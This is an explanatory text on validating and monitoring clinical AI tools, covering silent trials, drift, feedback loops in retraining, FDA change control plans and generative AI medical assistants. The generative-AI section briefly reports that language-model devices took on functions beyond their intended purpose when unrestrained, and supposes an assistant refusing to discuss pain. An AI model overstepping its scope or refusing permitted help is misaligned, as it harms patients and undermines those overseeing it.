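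Suppose an emergency department takes 50 chest X-rays a day, one of which shows a collapsed lung, and runs the collapsed-lung model silently for 50 days. It will have about 2,450 X-rays without a collapse, enough for a good estimate of the false-alarm rate, but only 50 with one. If the model finds 42 of those 50, its sensitivity is 0.84, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.92. That range includes both the maker's figure of 0.90 and a figure as low as 0.75. Van Calster and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases, which would take this department between three and seven months to collect. A hospital that takes five chest X-rays a day would need almost three years to reach 100.

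The hospital also needs a reference standard, and the cheapest is its radiologists' ordinary reports. If a radiologist overlooked a small collapse and the model found it, the silent trial would count this as a false alarm. A second radiologist could correct such errors by rereading every X-ray where the model and the report disagree, but would not see the cases that both missed.

Wong, Currey and colleagues say that health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools before checking them locally. In principle, a local check is hard to avoid for the second version of Epic's model, because each hospital that trains it on its own records ends up with a model that nobody else has tested. A hospital that passes the check knows how well the model predicts, but not whether the alerts help patients. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that suggested a benefit from Epic's model. It reported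 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts, but it compared periods before and after the change and relied on billing codes. If staff became more aware of sepsis and recorded milder cases, the death rate would have fallen even if the alerts saved nobody.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can prevent blindness. Thailand has had about 1,500 eye specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, so nurses in local clinics photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to specialists, who have usually replied within one or two weeks. Google developed a deep-learning system that could give a result in the clinic.

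*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared a deep learning algorithm with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them "gradable", meaning clear enough to assess. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues then watched nurses work with such a system and interviewed them at 11 clinics.

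The clinics' images were often less clear. Lighting varied between clinics, and nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour. The system was designed to reject any image below a set quality, and an April 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review* reported that it rejected more than a fifth of them. The study's rule was to send patients with rejected images to a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses thought the rejected images showed healthy eyes, and spent time retaking or editing them. The system also had to upload each image over the internet, and one nurse reported screening only 10 patients in two hours because the connection was slow.

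The rejection rule can cause many unnecessary referrals. Suppose 1,000 patients come for screening, 100 of them have eye damage that needs a specialist, and the system has the same sensitivity and specificity as the collapsed-lung model, 0.90. If it could read every image, it would refer 180 people, half of whom needed to go. Now suppose it rejects a fifth of the images, regardless of eye damage, and the clinic refers all 200 of those patients. The system refers 144 of the other 800, half of whom have eye damage. Of the 344 people referred, only 92, or 27%, needed to go. The screening programme as a whole now has a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.72, but both would still be 0.90 in a test on readable images.

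The nurses also saw advantages in the system. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) says it could help them identify a positive result at once and refer the patient sooner. Some nurses hoped to use its results to persuade doctors who dismissed their assessments. Patients took part under medical supervision. The harms Beede and colleagues describe are wasted journeys, lost work and worry, and they don't report that the system missed more disease than the specialists did.

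The team changed the rule during the study so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel. This didn't require changing the model. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later prospective study in the national programme, found the system about as accurate as retina specialists. Of the patients the system flagged, 79.2% had the condition, compared with 75.6% of those the specialists flagged. The researchers still advised anyone introducing such a system on a large scale to take working conditions into account.

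Google's researchers had known in general terms what to look for. *Lessons Learned from Developing ML for Healthcare* (Liu and Chen, December 2019) advised developers to fit tools into clinical work and to study them prospectively in real care. But researchers had to observe the clinics to learn how they were lit and how fast their internet was.

### Evaluating the tool together with the work around it

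McCradden and colleagues think evaluators should test an AI model together with the knowledge of how to use it, rather than the model alone. They compare the model with a drug, which helps or harms depending on the dose, the timing and the choice of patients, so doctors need to know how to use it. They call the combination of product and knowledge an "intervention ensemble". For an AI tool, the ensemble includes a defined use, the way the tool's output enters decisions, clinically relevant performance standards, results in different groups of patients, the conditions in which the tool works, and a plan for monitoring it.

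Their examples include Sepsis Watch, another sepsis warning system, whose success depended heavily on nurses who urged care teams to respond. They also cite reviews in which two-fifths of the AI tools tested in clinical trials did no better than standard care. Accurate tools can fail this way if nobody acts on their output, or if the action doesn't help.

In *Artificial Intelligence Model Development and Validation*, a chapter in a US National Academy of Medicine book, Liu, Estiri and colleagues (2022) give the example of a model that identifies a woman who probably has an undiagnosed irregular heartbeat. If the clinic has no portable heart monitor to confirm it, even an accurate prediction doesn't improve her care. They suggest assessing each prediction together with the action it triggers, including the action's cost and the clinic's capacity to provide it.

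The collapsed-lung model depends on capacity in the same way. Suppose 40% of patients with a collapsed lung arrive at night, when the hospital has no radiologist on duty and X-rays wait until morning. Moving their X-rays up the queue doesn't help them until morning. The model flags 90% of the others, so it can speed up care for at most 54% of patients with a collapsed lung. Raising its sensitivity to 95% would lift that figure only to 57%, so the hospital would gain more from a night radiologist.

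A trial of a whole arrangement can show that patients did no better, but not why. To find the fault, the maker would still need to test the file handling, the model and the screen separately. The results may also apply less well to other hospitals than an accuracy figure would, since staff and shifts differ. Regulators can authorise a product and its instructions, but not a hospital's night staffing. Testing the whole arrangement is therefore better for judging whether a tool is worth using than for checking that its parts work.

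### A trial of AI in breast screening

Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, the usual practice, or by radiologists with AI support. The software scored each image for risk, so that one radiologist could read most of them and two could read those with the highest scores. The medical news service ecancer reported in January 2026 that interim results had shown this cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

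Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the main results in *The Lancet* that month, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. The trial also counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. These include cancers the radiologists missed, and they matter more to patients than agreement with a panel. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI screening was not much worse on this outcome, but weaker evidence that it was better.

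The figures allow a rough estimate of what the extra detection achieved. If screening without AI found 74 cancers for every 26 that appeared before the next screening (interval cancers), then an AI group of the same size, with 12% fewer interval cancers and a sensitivity of 80.5%, would have had about 23 interval cancers and 95 found by screening. Radiologists with AI therefore found about 21 more cancers, while only 3 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the other 18 would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have made the woman ill, in which case finding them led to treatment she didn't need. Telling the two apart would take years of further follow-up, including a count of deaths from breast cancer.

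Within those limits, the trial tested the change in radiologists' work that a screening programme would adopt along with the software. It compared this with having two radiologists read each mammogram, as is common in Europe. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so a hospital there would need a trial with a different control group to learn whether the same software would help its patients.

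## Systems that change after release, or whose patients change

An accuracy study or a trial measures a model over one period, but hospitals use the model for years. Suppose an emergency department starts using the collapsed-lung model in 2026. By 2028, the department may have bought new X-ray machines, the maker may have released a retrained network, or the software may be adjusting its own parameters every night. All three changes can be called "drift", but each leaves a different part of the maker's evidence valid.

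| What changes | Earlier evidence that still holds | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, machines or working habits, while the model stays fixed | Tests of the software, any proof about the network, and the accuracy result as a record of its time | Accuracy in today's patients, and whether radiologists still respond usefully to the flags |
| The model, at each new release | Tests of code that the update didn't touch, the intended use, and what users said they needed | Accuracy, proofs and the check on the hospital's copy, and a user study if the flags behave differently |
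| The model, all the time | Tests of the surrounding code and the fallback rules | Whether the updating process is reliable, because any accuracy figure describes a version that has already gone |

### A fixed model in a hospital that changes

Device rules mostly tie new checks to changes in the design. A maker that alters the network has to verify it again. If a hospital buys a new X-ray machine, the design hasn't changed, so those rules require no new checks even if the network performs worse on the machine's images. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, makes this point about generative AI, whose performance may drift without any discrete modification, but it applies equally to a model that never changes. Makers must still investigate complaints and report serious incidents, but a radiologist who gets a few more false alarms each week may never complain.

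When patients change after release, the maker's old result remains true. The model did find 180 of 200 collapsed lungs, and the software still handles a missing file as it did in the tests. But the result from those 200 patients no longer justifies conclusions about the patients arriving now. This drift therefore undermines validation first, and verification fails only if somebody collects new X-rays, repeats the test and finds a sensitivity below the required 0.85.

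Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems in one large health-care organisation for 18 to 24 months after release. All four had met their acceptance criteria, and nobody changed the models or their thresholds during the study. Besides the c statistic, Kopanitsa tracked calibration by fitting the formula

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

where *q* is the predicted risk and *p* the rate at which the outcome really occurred. A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept *a* of 0 and a slope *b* of 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

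| What the system predicts | c statistic: before release, first 6 months, later | Calibration slope: before release, first 6 months, later |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| A bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

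The intensive-care model's intercept also fell, to −0.36. On the usual reading of these figures, patients to whom it gave a 50% risk had a true risk of about 41%, and those it gave 5% had about 8%. It still ranked patients nearly as well as before, so the c statistic alone would have shown almost no change in the first six months. But a ward that acts on every score above a fixed threshold needs the risks to be accurate. The scan model lost more of its ranking ability than the others and less of its calibration.

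In the intensive-care and sepsis models, more of the recent vital signs and laboratory results were missing when the software made its predictions. In the intensive-care model, worsening calibration was about eight times as strongly linked to missing inputs as to patients' demographics, on a standardised scale. A change in when nurses type up their observations could therefore harm calibration more than a change in who the patients are. This is an association in four anonymous systems at one organisation, and some of the early loss may reflect validation data being tidier than live records. Kopanitsa also didn't measure the treatments that the alerts prompted, which can change the figures too.

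Other studies differ on how fast models decay. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* found little loss over ten years in Hong Kong's public hospitals. A model trained on patients from 2008 and tested on those from 2018 had a c statistic of 0.852, against 0.878 for one trained on 2017 data. The best model, at 0.881, was trained on 2013 data. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), by contrast, a model trained on a single year of records lost 11.5% of its performance at Duke within two years. A method designed to resist drift lost 2.64%. Another method lost only 1.77% over eight years but had the poorest worst-case performance, so slow decay may only reflect poor performance from the start.

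The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes models that predicted deaths in Maryland hospitals from 1.83 million discharge records. The models stayed useful for more than a year, then gradually declined.

Whether a model appears to have deteriorated can depend on the measure. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* used records from 2018 to 2023 to test a model that predicts which emergency patients will be admitted. Its c statistic averaged 0.875, slightly better than the 0.860 on its 2016–2017 training data. But its average daily bed error rose from 0.04 to 7.42, with most of the deterioration between 2020 and 2022. The starting error is optimistic because it was measured on the training data, but a hospital planning its beds would still notice an error of seven a day. Retraining every six months raised the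 c statistic to 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better.

Sometimes a single change in medical practice is enough to make a model's predictions worse. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that predicted death in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. At one hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two blood tests, one for heart failure and one for clots. The c statistic dropped by 0.12 for patients with lung disease, and after the change in the heart-failure test it dropped by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. The researchers detected no shift when two other hospitals upgraded a third test to a more sensitive version, although that looks like the more serious change.

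They also found that retraining the model whenever a detector detected a shift worked better during the Covid-19 pandemic than leaving it unchanged. An improvement is plausible, but the reported gain of 0.44 in the c statistic isn't, because it would mean that the unchanged model was hardly better than guessing and the retrained one almost perfect.

### What a hospital can monitor

Accuracy is slow to monitor because it can't be measured until outcomes are known. That took 3 to 14 days for Kopanitsa's sepsis system and 2 to 8 weeks for the clinic system, whereas staff could count missing inputs as soon as the software ran.

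To monitor a system's sensitivity, an emergency department that takes 50 chest X-rays a day, one of which shows a collapsed lung, needs a radiologist to reread the X-rays and a rule for raising the alarm, such as 17 or more misses among the last 100 collapsed lungs. If sensitivity is still 0.90, this rule gives a false alarm about 2% of the time. If sensitivity has fallen to 0.80, the rule detects the drop about 81% of the time. However, collecting the 100 cases takes more than three months.

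Counting flags is much quicker and needs no radiologist. The model normally flags about 41 of the 350 X-rays in a week. If a new machine doubled the false-alarm rate from 10% to 20%, the count would rise to about 75, and the department would know within days. A fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 would be more dangerous, but it would lower the count by less than one X-ray a week, which nobody could distinguish from chance.

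Comparing new images with older ones can help in between. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested three methods of doing this on chest X-rays from the period when Covid-19 appeared. Monitoring performance was a poor guide to whether the images had changed, and the detectors' success depended heavily on the number of images and on which patients they came from. A detected shift is only a reason to investigate, since many changes in the images will be harmless.

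*Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* reports interviews in which participants commonly described models that failed on new groups of patients. Someone has to check for such failures, and the "vacuum" in the title is the uncertainty about whose job that is.

### When a useful model looks worse

A prediction can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model warns when hospital patients are about to deteriorate. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment. The model flags 90 of these and 90 patients who would not deteriorate. Doctors treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents deterioration in 60 of the 90 who would otherwise have deteriorated.

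| | Nobody acts on the flags | Doctors treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 40 |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 90 of 180 | 30 of 180 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 17% |
| Sensitivity | 90 of 100, or 90% | 30 of 40, or 75% |
| Specificity | 810 of 900, or 90% | 810 of 960, or 84% |

The model is the same in both columns and 60 patients are better off, yet every measure of its accuracy has fallen. It would now fail a specification that required a sensitivity of 0.85. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might switch the model off, and the 60 events would no longer be prevented.

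The records can't settle the matter, because a useless model could also have produced the second column. Perhaps only 40 patients were ever going to deteriorate, the model flagged 30 of them and raised 150 false alarms, and the treatment did nothing.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe how a model's success can make its predictions appear wrong. In their example, a model predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, and doctors who respond with fluids and steroids may prevent it. The paper contrasts a weather forecast, which doesn't affect the rain, with a forecast that oil will cost more next week, which can lead people to buy today.

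The collapsed-lung model is closer to the weather forecast. The lung has already collapsed when the machine takes the X-ray, and opening the image sooner can't change that. A flag could still affect the record if it makes a radiologist look harder and report a small collapse they would otherwise have missed. But a later CT scan would show whether the lung had collapsed, with or without the flag, and models that predict future events have no equivalent check.

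A fair test is a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns wards or hospitals to use the model or not, then compares their patients. If the worked example is right, about 10% of patients will deteriorate on the wards without the model and 4% on the wards with it, whatever has happened to its sensitivity. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. They also suggest recording how often doctors follow the model's advice. If most flagged patients received treatment, falling accuracy might mean that the treatment is preventing deterioration. If hardly any did, the model has probably got worse.

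Developers can also train a model to predict what would happen under a stated treatment, such as a patient's risk of deteriorating without treatment. Its accuracy then has a clear meaning because the treatment is specified. But developers need data from randomised trials, or must assume they know every reason why doctors treated some patients and not others.

### When a harmful model looks better

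van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when feedback has the opposite effect. In their example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, because it has side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and decides to treat only patients with a good forecast, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped.

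In an invented example, a hospital has 100 patients with slow tumours, 70 of whom survive six months with or without radiotherapy, and 100 with fast tumours, of whom 50 survive with it and 30 without. When the hospital treats everyone, 120 patients survive and the model's c statistic is 0.60. Under the new policy, 100 survive and the c statistic rises to 0.70. The model's measured accuracy improves even though 20 more people die, because the policy based on its forecasts lowers survival among the patients it expected to do badly.

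The hospital wouldn't have found this problem through external validation. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that a model's accuracy on past patients doesn't show whether a policy based on it will help, because the policy changes who gets treated. They prove a similar result for calibration. If a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes didn't affect outcomes. In the deterioration example, the flagged patients' risk fell from 50% to 17%. If it had stayed at 50%, the treatment would have prevented nothing.

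The proofs assume two groups of patients, one treatment, and a past in which doctors treated everybody or nobody. Real wards are more complicated, and van Amsterdam and colleagues don't claim to know how often such harm occurs. Still, the result means that a hospital can't take a falling c statistic as a sign of harm, or a steady one as a sign of safety, unless it also knows how treatment has changed.

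### Retraining on altered records

The obvious remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent patients, which worked in several of the drift studies, but feedback can make it backfire. In the deterioration example, the new records show a 17% risk for patients like the 180 flagged ones. If the alert threshold is 30%, a model retrained on these records will stop flagging them. Doctors who relied on the alerts will stop treating them, and 90 of the 180 will deteriorate again. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) describe the general problem in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. When a risk score already guides treatment, a new score fitted to the resulting data is miscalibrated once it replaces the old one.

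Retraining can also entrench a model's mistakes. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a model that predicts death in intensive care, using records of 31,269 stays at a Boston hospital. They assumed that when the model wrongly predicts death, doctors may switch the patient to palliative care, and the patient then dies. The record then matches the prediction, and the next version of the model learns from that record.

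When trust in the model was complete, its false-positive rate on untouched test data rose with each update, while the c statistic stayed about the same. The model still ranked patients in roughly the right order, but it flagged more and more of those who could have lived. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 would die, a model with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.20 flags 80 of those 100 and 180 others. In the worst case, all 180 others also die, and every flag appears correct in the hospital's records.

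In the simulation, a model trained on data up to 1997 and never updated did better than one retrained each year on outcomes its own predictions had affected. Without that feedback, the model updated yearly did much better. Hospitals can't tell from the records alone whether such feedback is present. The simulation is deliberately severe, since real doctors overrule models and some patients in palliative care would have died anyway. Adam and colleagues found that even partial scepticism among doctors considerably slowed the damage from feedback.

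A follow-up paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), compared ways to limit this amplification. Frequent updates did no more harm than rare ones if developers kept the original training data, but much more if they trained only on a moving window of recent patients. Models also lasted longer if they were simpler or used a threshold that gave fewer false positives. On the intensive-care data, the most effective correction was to exclude from retraining every patient whom the current model had flagged. This removes the corrupted records, but also many of the patients whose data would be most useful for training.

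### Changes agreed in advance

Under ordinary US rules, a maker must assess each update separately and submit a new application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Switching to a better network often meets that threshold, so makers may leave a model unchanged even as its performance drifts. A predetermined change control plan, which the FDA authorises together with the device, lets the maker carry out listed changes later without applying again. Congress gave the agency explicit power to authorise these plans in December 2022, and the current guidance for AI devices dates from August 2025. In it, the FDA asks for three documents, which for the collapsed-lung model might look like this.

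| Part of the plan | What the maker would write |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the network up to twice a year so that it keeps its accuracy on new X-ray machines. Release the same version to every hospital |
| Modification protocol | Collect new X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data. Require a Wilson lower bound of at least 0.85 for sensitivity and a set minimum for specificity, overall and for each type of machine. Tell hospitals what changed, and restore the old version if problems appear |
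| Impact assessment | Explain the risks of each change, such as losing accuracy on older machines, and how the protocol controls them |

The maker can propose both automatic and manual changes, and the changes can differ between hospitals. They must stay within the device's intended use, so a maker that wanted the device to flag collapsed lungs in children would normally have to apply again. The maker must also follow the protocol as written, so if the retrained network reaches a lower bound of 0.84, the maker can't decide afterwards that 0.84 is good enough.

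Under the plan, the FDA and the maker settle the validation questions early by agreeing that 0.85 is an adequate target for this use. What remains is mostly verification that each new version meets it. This is reasonable as long as the target still suits the hospitals. If emergency departments started sending patients home because an X-ray was not flagged, every update could still meet a target that was chosen for a different use.

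The plan also needs to limit the number of attempts. If the maker retrains ten times without getting the true sensitivity above 0.85, tests each version on 200 fresh cases and releases the first that passes, the chance that a version passes by luck rises from 1 in 40 for a single test to more than 1 in 5. Reusing the same 200 cases would be no better, because they would gradually become tuning data. The plan should also compare each version with the one the FDA authorised, not only with the last one. Otherwise, a protocol that tolerated a loss of one percentage point per update could lose ten points in ten updates without breaking its rule. US law takes a similar precaution by requiring competitors to compare their devices with a predicate as it was before any changes under its plan.

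A plan permits changes but doesn't ensure that anyone notices when one is needed. A maker with an excellent plan and no monitoring could leave the network unchanged while hospitals replaced all their machines.

In February 2020, before there was a law on such plans, the FDA authorised software that guides users through an ultrasound scan of the heart, with a plan for later modifications. But most of the AI devices now on the US market reached it before the first final guidance on plans appeared in December 2024, and updates to a device without a plan still go through the ordinary rules. Under a comparable provision in the EU's AI Act, changes that the maker fixed in advance and that the first assessment covered don't count as a substantial modification, which would require another assessment.

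### Validating the updating process

A model that learns continuously may have no releases to test, but its maker could instead validate the process that produces the versions, as device makers already do for sterile packaging. In 2019 the FDA published a proposal for discussion, which became the basis for today's change control plans. The maker would specify the changes it expected and a protocol for making them, and software could then check each update automatically.

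Martin Haimerl examined that proposal in a chapter of *The Upper-Rhine Artificial Intelligence Symposium UR-AI 2020* (Christ and Quint, 2020). He used one of the FDA's examples, an intensive-care monitor that learns from a unit's patients when to sound the alarm. Haimerl argued that the automatic check is itself a feature of the device, so the maker should have to validate it in real clinical use. He proposed doing this in two rounds. The regulator would first clear a fixed version, which the maker would use to learn how the technical measures relate to patient outcomes. The regulator would consider clearing the automatic updates only after that.

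His main objection is that an automatic check can measure only what someone programmed it to measure. If an update improves the monitor's alarm rates, nurses may come to rely on the alarms and watch patients less closely, so care could get worse despite the better figures. A nurse who transfers from another hospital, where the same product has adapted differently, may misjudge what the absence of an alarm means. The standard for usability testing calls for the final test to use the final version of a device or an equivalent one, but a device that keeps changing has no final version.

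If nurses in the unit give a drug as soon as they suspect trouble, the monitor could also learn to recognise the effects of the drug instead of the trouble. It would then score well on the unit's records, but if nurses started waiting for the alarm before giving the drug, the alarm might never sound. The maker often cannot fix such a fault by correcting a line of code, and has to change the data or the training instead, which may break something else.

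A maker would have to prove more about a learning process than about a sterile packing line. A packing line is validated for stated temperatures, pressures and materials, and staff stop it when a reading goes outside the limits. A learning process takes in whatever the hospital produces, including mislabelled X-rays and the output of machines that didn't exist when the maker validated the process. Haimerl would require evidence that the process responds predictably to all of these inputs.

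A maker can gather part of that evidence by running the updating process on old records from many hospitals, deliberately corrupting some of them, and counting how often the automatic check accepts a version it should have rejected. If the check accepted no bad version in 59 independent runs, the maker could be 95% confident that the process releases a bad version for fewer than 5% of such sets of records. However, independent sets are scarce, because ten years of records from one hospital don't count as ten independent trials. A 5% rate would also be far too high for a device that updates itself every night.

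A replay also can't show the effects of acting on the predictions, because doctors never saw them. Adam and colleagues point out the same limit for silent trials. The limit matters less for the collapsed-lung model, because a CT scan can confirm the answer whether or not the model flagged the patient. It matters a great deal for a sepsis model, because its alerts affect which patients develop sepsis and therefore the data the next version learns from.

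## Generative AI with open-ended inputs

The collapsed-lung model only turns chest X-rays into scores, however often its maker retrains it. Generative AI produces new text, images or sound. Many of its medical uses rely on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Suppose the same maker sells an assistant for patients who have gone home after treatment for a collapsed lung. Patients can type any question into a phone, and the assistant answers in ordinary language. The maker rents the underlying language model from a larger company instead of training its own.

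Regulators have little experience with such devices. The US health department told the trade news site MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) counts one, a product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices cleared, describes the product as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, so it and the health department may disagree only about whether to call the product generative AI.

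The FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. In it, the FDA proposes no policy and leaves open whether it already has the legal power to do what it discusses. The paper contains 26 questions for the public, with comments due by 19 October. The law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), expects that formal policy may take months or years, because the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices came years before the main guidance.

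### What changes when a device accepts any question

The FDA doubts that its usual approach of testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs will work here, because the range of both "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

The number of possible inputs alone can't be the reason, because nobody could test every possible X-ray either. The maker of the collapsed-lung model sampled from a population it could describe, adults who have a chest X-ray in an emergency department. The assistant has no such population before release, because patients decide what to ask once they have seen what it can do, and each message depends on the last reply. The assistant's maker could start with questions patients have asked the hospital's telephone nurses, but people may well type things to a machine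 that they wouldn't ask a nurse.

The assistant also handles many kinds of request. One patient asks whether it is safe to fly, another asks how much ibuprofen to take, and a third mentions a sharp pain and shortness of breath, which could mean that the lung has collapsed again. The error rate on one kind of request is weak evidence about the error rate on another. If the maker wanted 200 graded answers for each of 50 kinds of request, doctors would have to grade 10,000 answers.

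A language model can also give different answers to the same question, because it builds its reply a piece at a time and usually picks each piece at random from the likeliest candidates. Suppose the developers ask 400 questions once each and 380 answers are acceptable. One device with this 95% score might fail the same 20 questions every time, while another might fail each question 1 time in 20. If the developers asked every question five times, the first device would get 95% of the questions right all five times and the second only about 77%. The first device's developers can look for what the 20 questions have in common, but the second device could fail on any question. Developers can remove the randomness by making the model always pick the likeliest piece, but a small change in the patient's wording may still change the answer.

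A good answer can take many forms. Doctors might all accept "don't fly until an X-ray shows that the lung has healed", yet disagree about an answer that tells the patient to ask at the next appointment. The lack of a test oracle is an old problem, but a CT scan could at least settle whether the X-ray model was right about a collapsed lung. Innolitics reports that the FDA is considering two comparators for open-ended answers: the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or a median clinician in practice. A product could meet the second standard and fail the first, so its maker needs to choose one before testing.

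The assistant's intended use has no clear boundary either. Unlike the X-ray model, it can answer a question about a patient's new heart pills, and probably will. The AI Airlock, a programme in which the British medicines and devices regulator tries out new kinds of AI device with their developers, found that devices based on language models took on functions outside their intended purpose when unrestrained. But a maker can also restrain the assistant too much. If it refuses to discuss pain because a patient might need a doctor, it is no use to somebody who has just had a chest tube removed.

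### Another company's model

The assistant's maker can't inspect the training data of the language model it rents, and may not know when its supplier changes the model. The FDA would evaluate the finished device as patients will use it. WSGR, another law firm, explains that results for the language model alone are unlikely to be enough, because the answers also depend on the maker's instructions to the model, the documents it can consult, its safety filters and the screen design.

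The FDA is also considering a confidential file in which the language model's developer would describe the model's structure, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and how the developer will give notice of updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their own applications with the developer's permission. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares it to the files that capsule manufacturers already submit, which let drug companies use a capsule without learning its recipe. Filing would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that model developers have little incentive to disclose. According to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials, the file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its product is safe and effective.

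Until such files exist, the maker depends on its contract, in which it can insist on a fixed version of the model and advance notice of changes. Innolitics also suggests running the same test questions on the device every night to detect unannounced changes. This would probably catch a large change quickly, but only if it affects the answers to those questions.

### Rating the risk

The scheme in the FDA's paper rates each function of a device on two scales. The first is how far the function acts on its own, from giving plain information, such as a patient's risk of heart disease, to giving information that directs the user to do something, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting with no supervision. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

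| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The device gives advice | Hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Whether chest pain needs an emergency visit, or how to adjust long-acting insulin |
| The device acts by itself | Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection | Starting the orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" to the assistant's reply doesn't make the reply less directive. A function may be rated riskier if it is for patients rather than doctors, since patients are less able to spot a mistake. The FDA would also consider how a whole conversation might develop, because a chat that begins with general information can end with the assistant telling someone to stay at home. Sending every patient to the emergency department also counts as a harm.

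Lenz, writing on the FDA Law Blog on 3 September, compares the scheme with the usual method for device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The comparison holds only in part, because the first scale measures how directly a mistake can reach the patient but not how often the device makes mistakes. A nearly perfect device that acts alone could therefore harm fewer people than an unreliable one that only gives advice. The scheme is closer to V&V 40, the engineering standard that rates a model by its influence on a decision and the consequences of a wrong one.

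According to Covington, the scheme doesn't settle which software counts as a medical device, how much evidence the FDA would want in each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to the existing risk classes I, II and III.

### Assessing a device like a doctor

Medical students take exams and treat patients under supervision rather than being tested on every patient they might meet, and they continue to face checks after they qualify. The FDA is considering a "competency-based" assessment loosely modelled on this. Before release, the assessment would have two parts, benchmarking and clinical confirmation. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or cases with a scoring method, which different developers can reuse to compare results. The FDA lists ten elements to test, in four groups. The examples for the assistant are invented.

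| Group | What the FDA would want to know | A test for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Does it recognise emergencies, stay within its purpose and admit uncertainty? | In his sixth message, a patient mentions that he has to stop for breath in the middle of a sentence |
| Clinical proficiency | Does it have the knowledge, gather the right information, calculate correctly and explain clearly? | A patient asks about flying but doesn't say whether her lung has healed, so the assistant has to ask |
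| Generalisability | Does it do as well with reworded questions, long conversations and different groups of patients? | Five patients ask the same thing, one of them in poor English |
| Agentic skills, for devices that carry out tasks | Does it plan safely, notice when a tool fails and ask a person before doing something irreversible? | The hospital's booking system returns an error while the assistant is arranging an urgent appointment |

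The maker would fix the method and the pass mark in advance. The FDA would require the graders to be independent of both the maker and the language model's developer, even when a grader is itself a language model. Innolitics, which sells this kind of testing, argues that automatic graders save a great deal of money, because doctors can grade 1,000 reports by hand and the developers can use these to train a model that grades the other 9,000.

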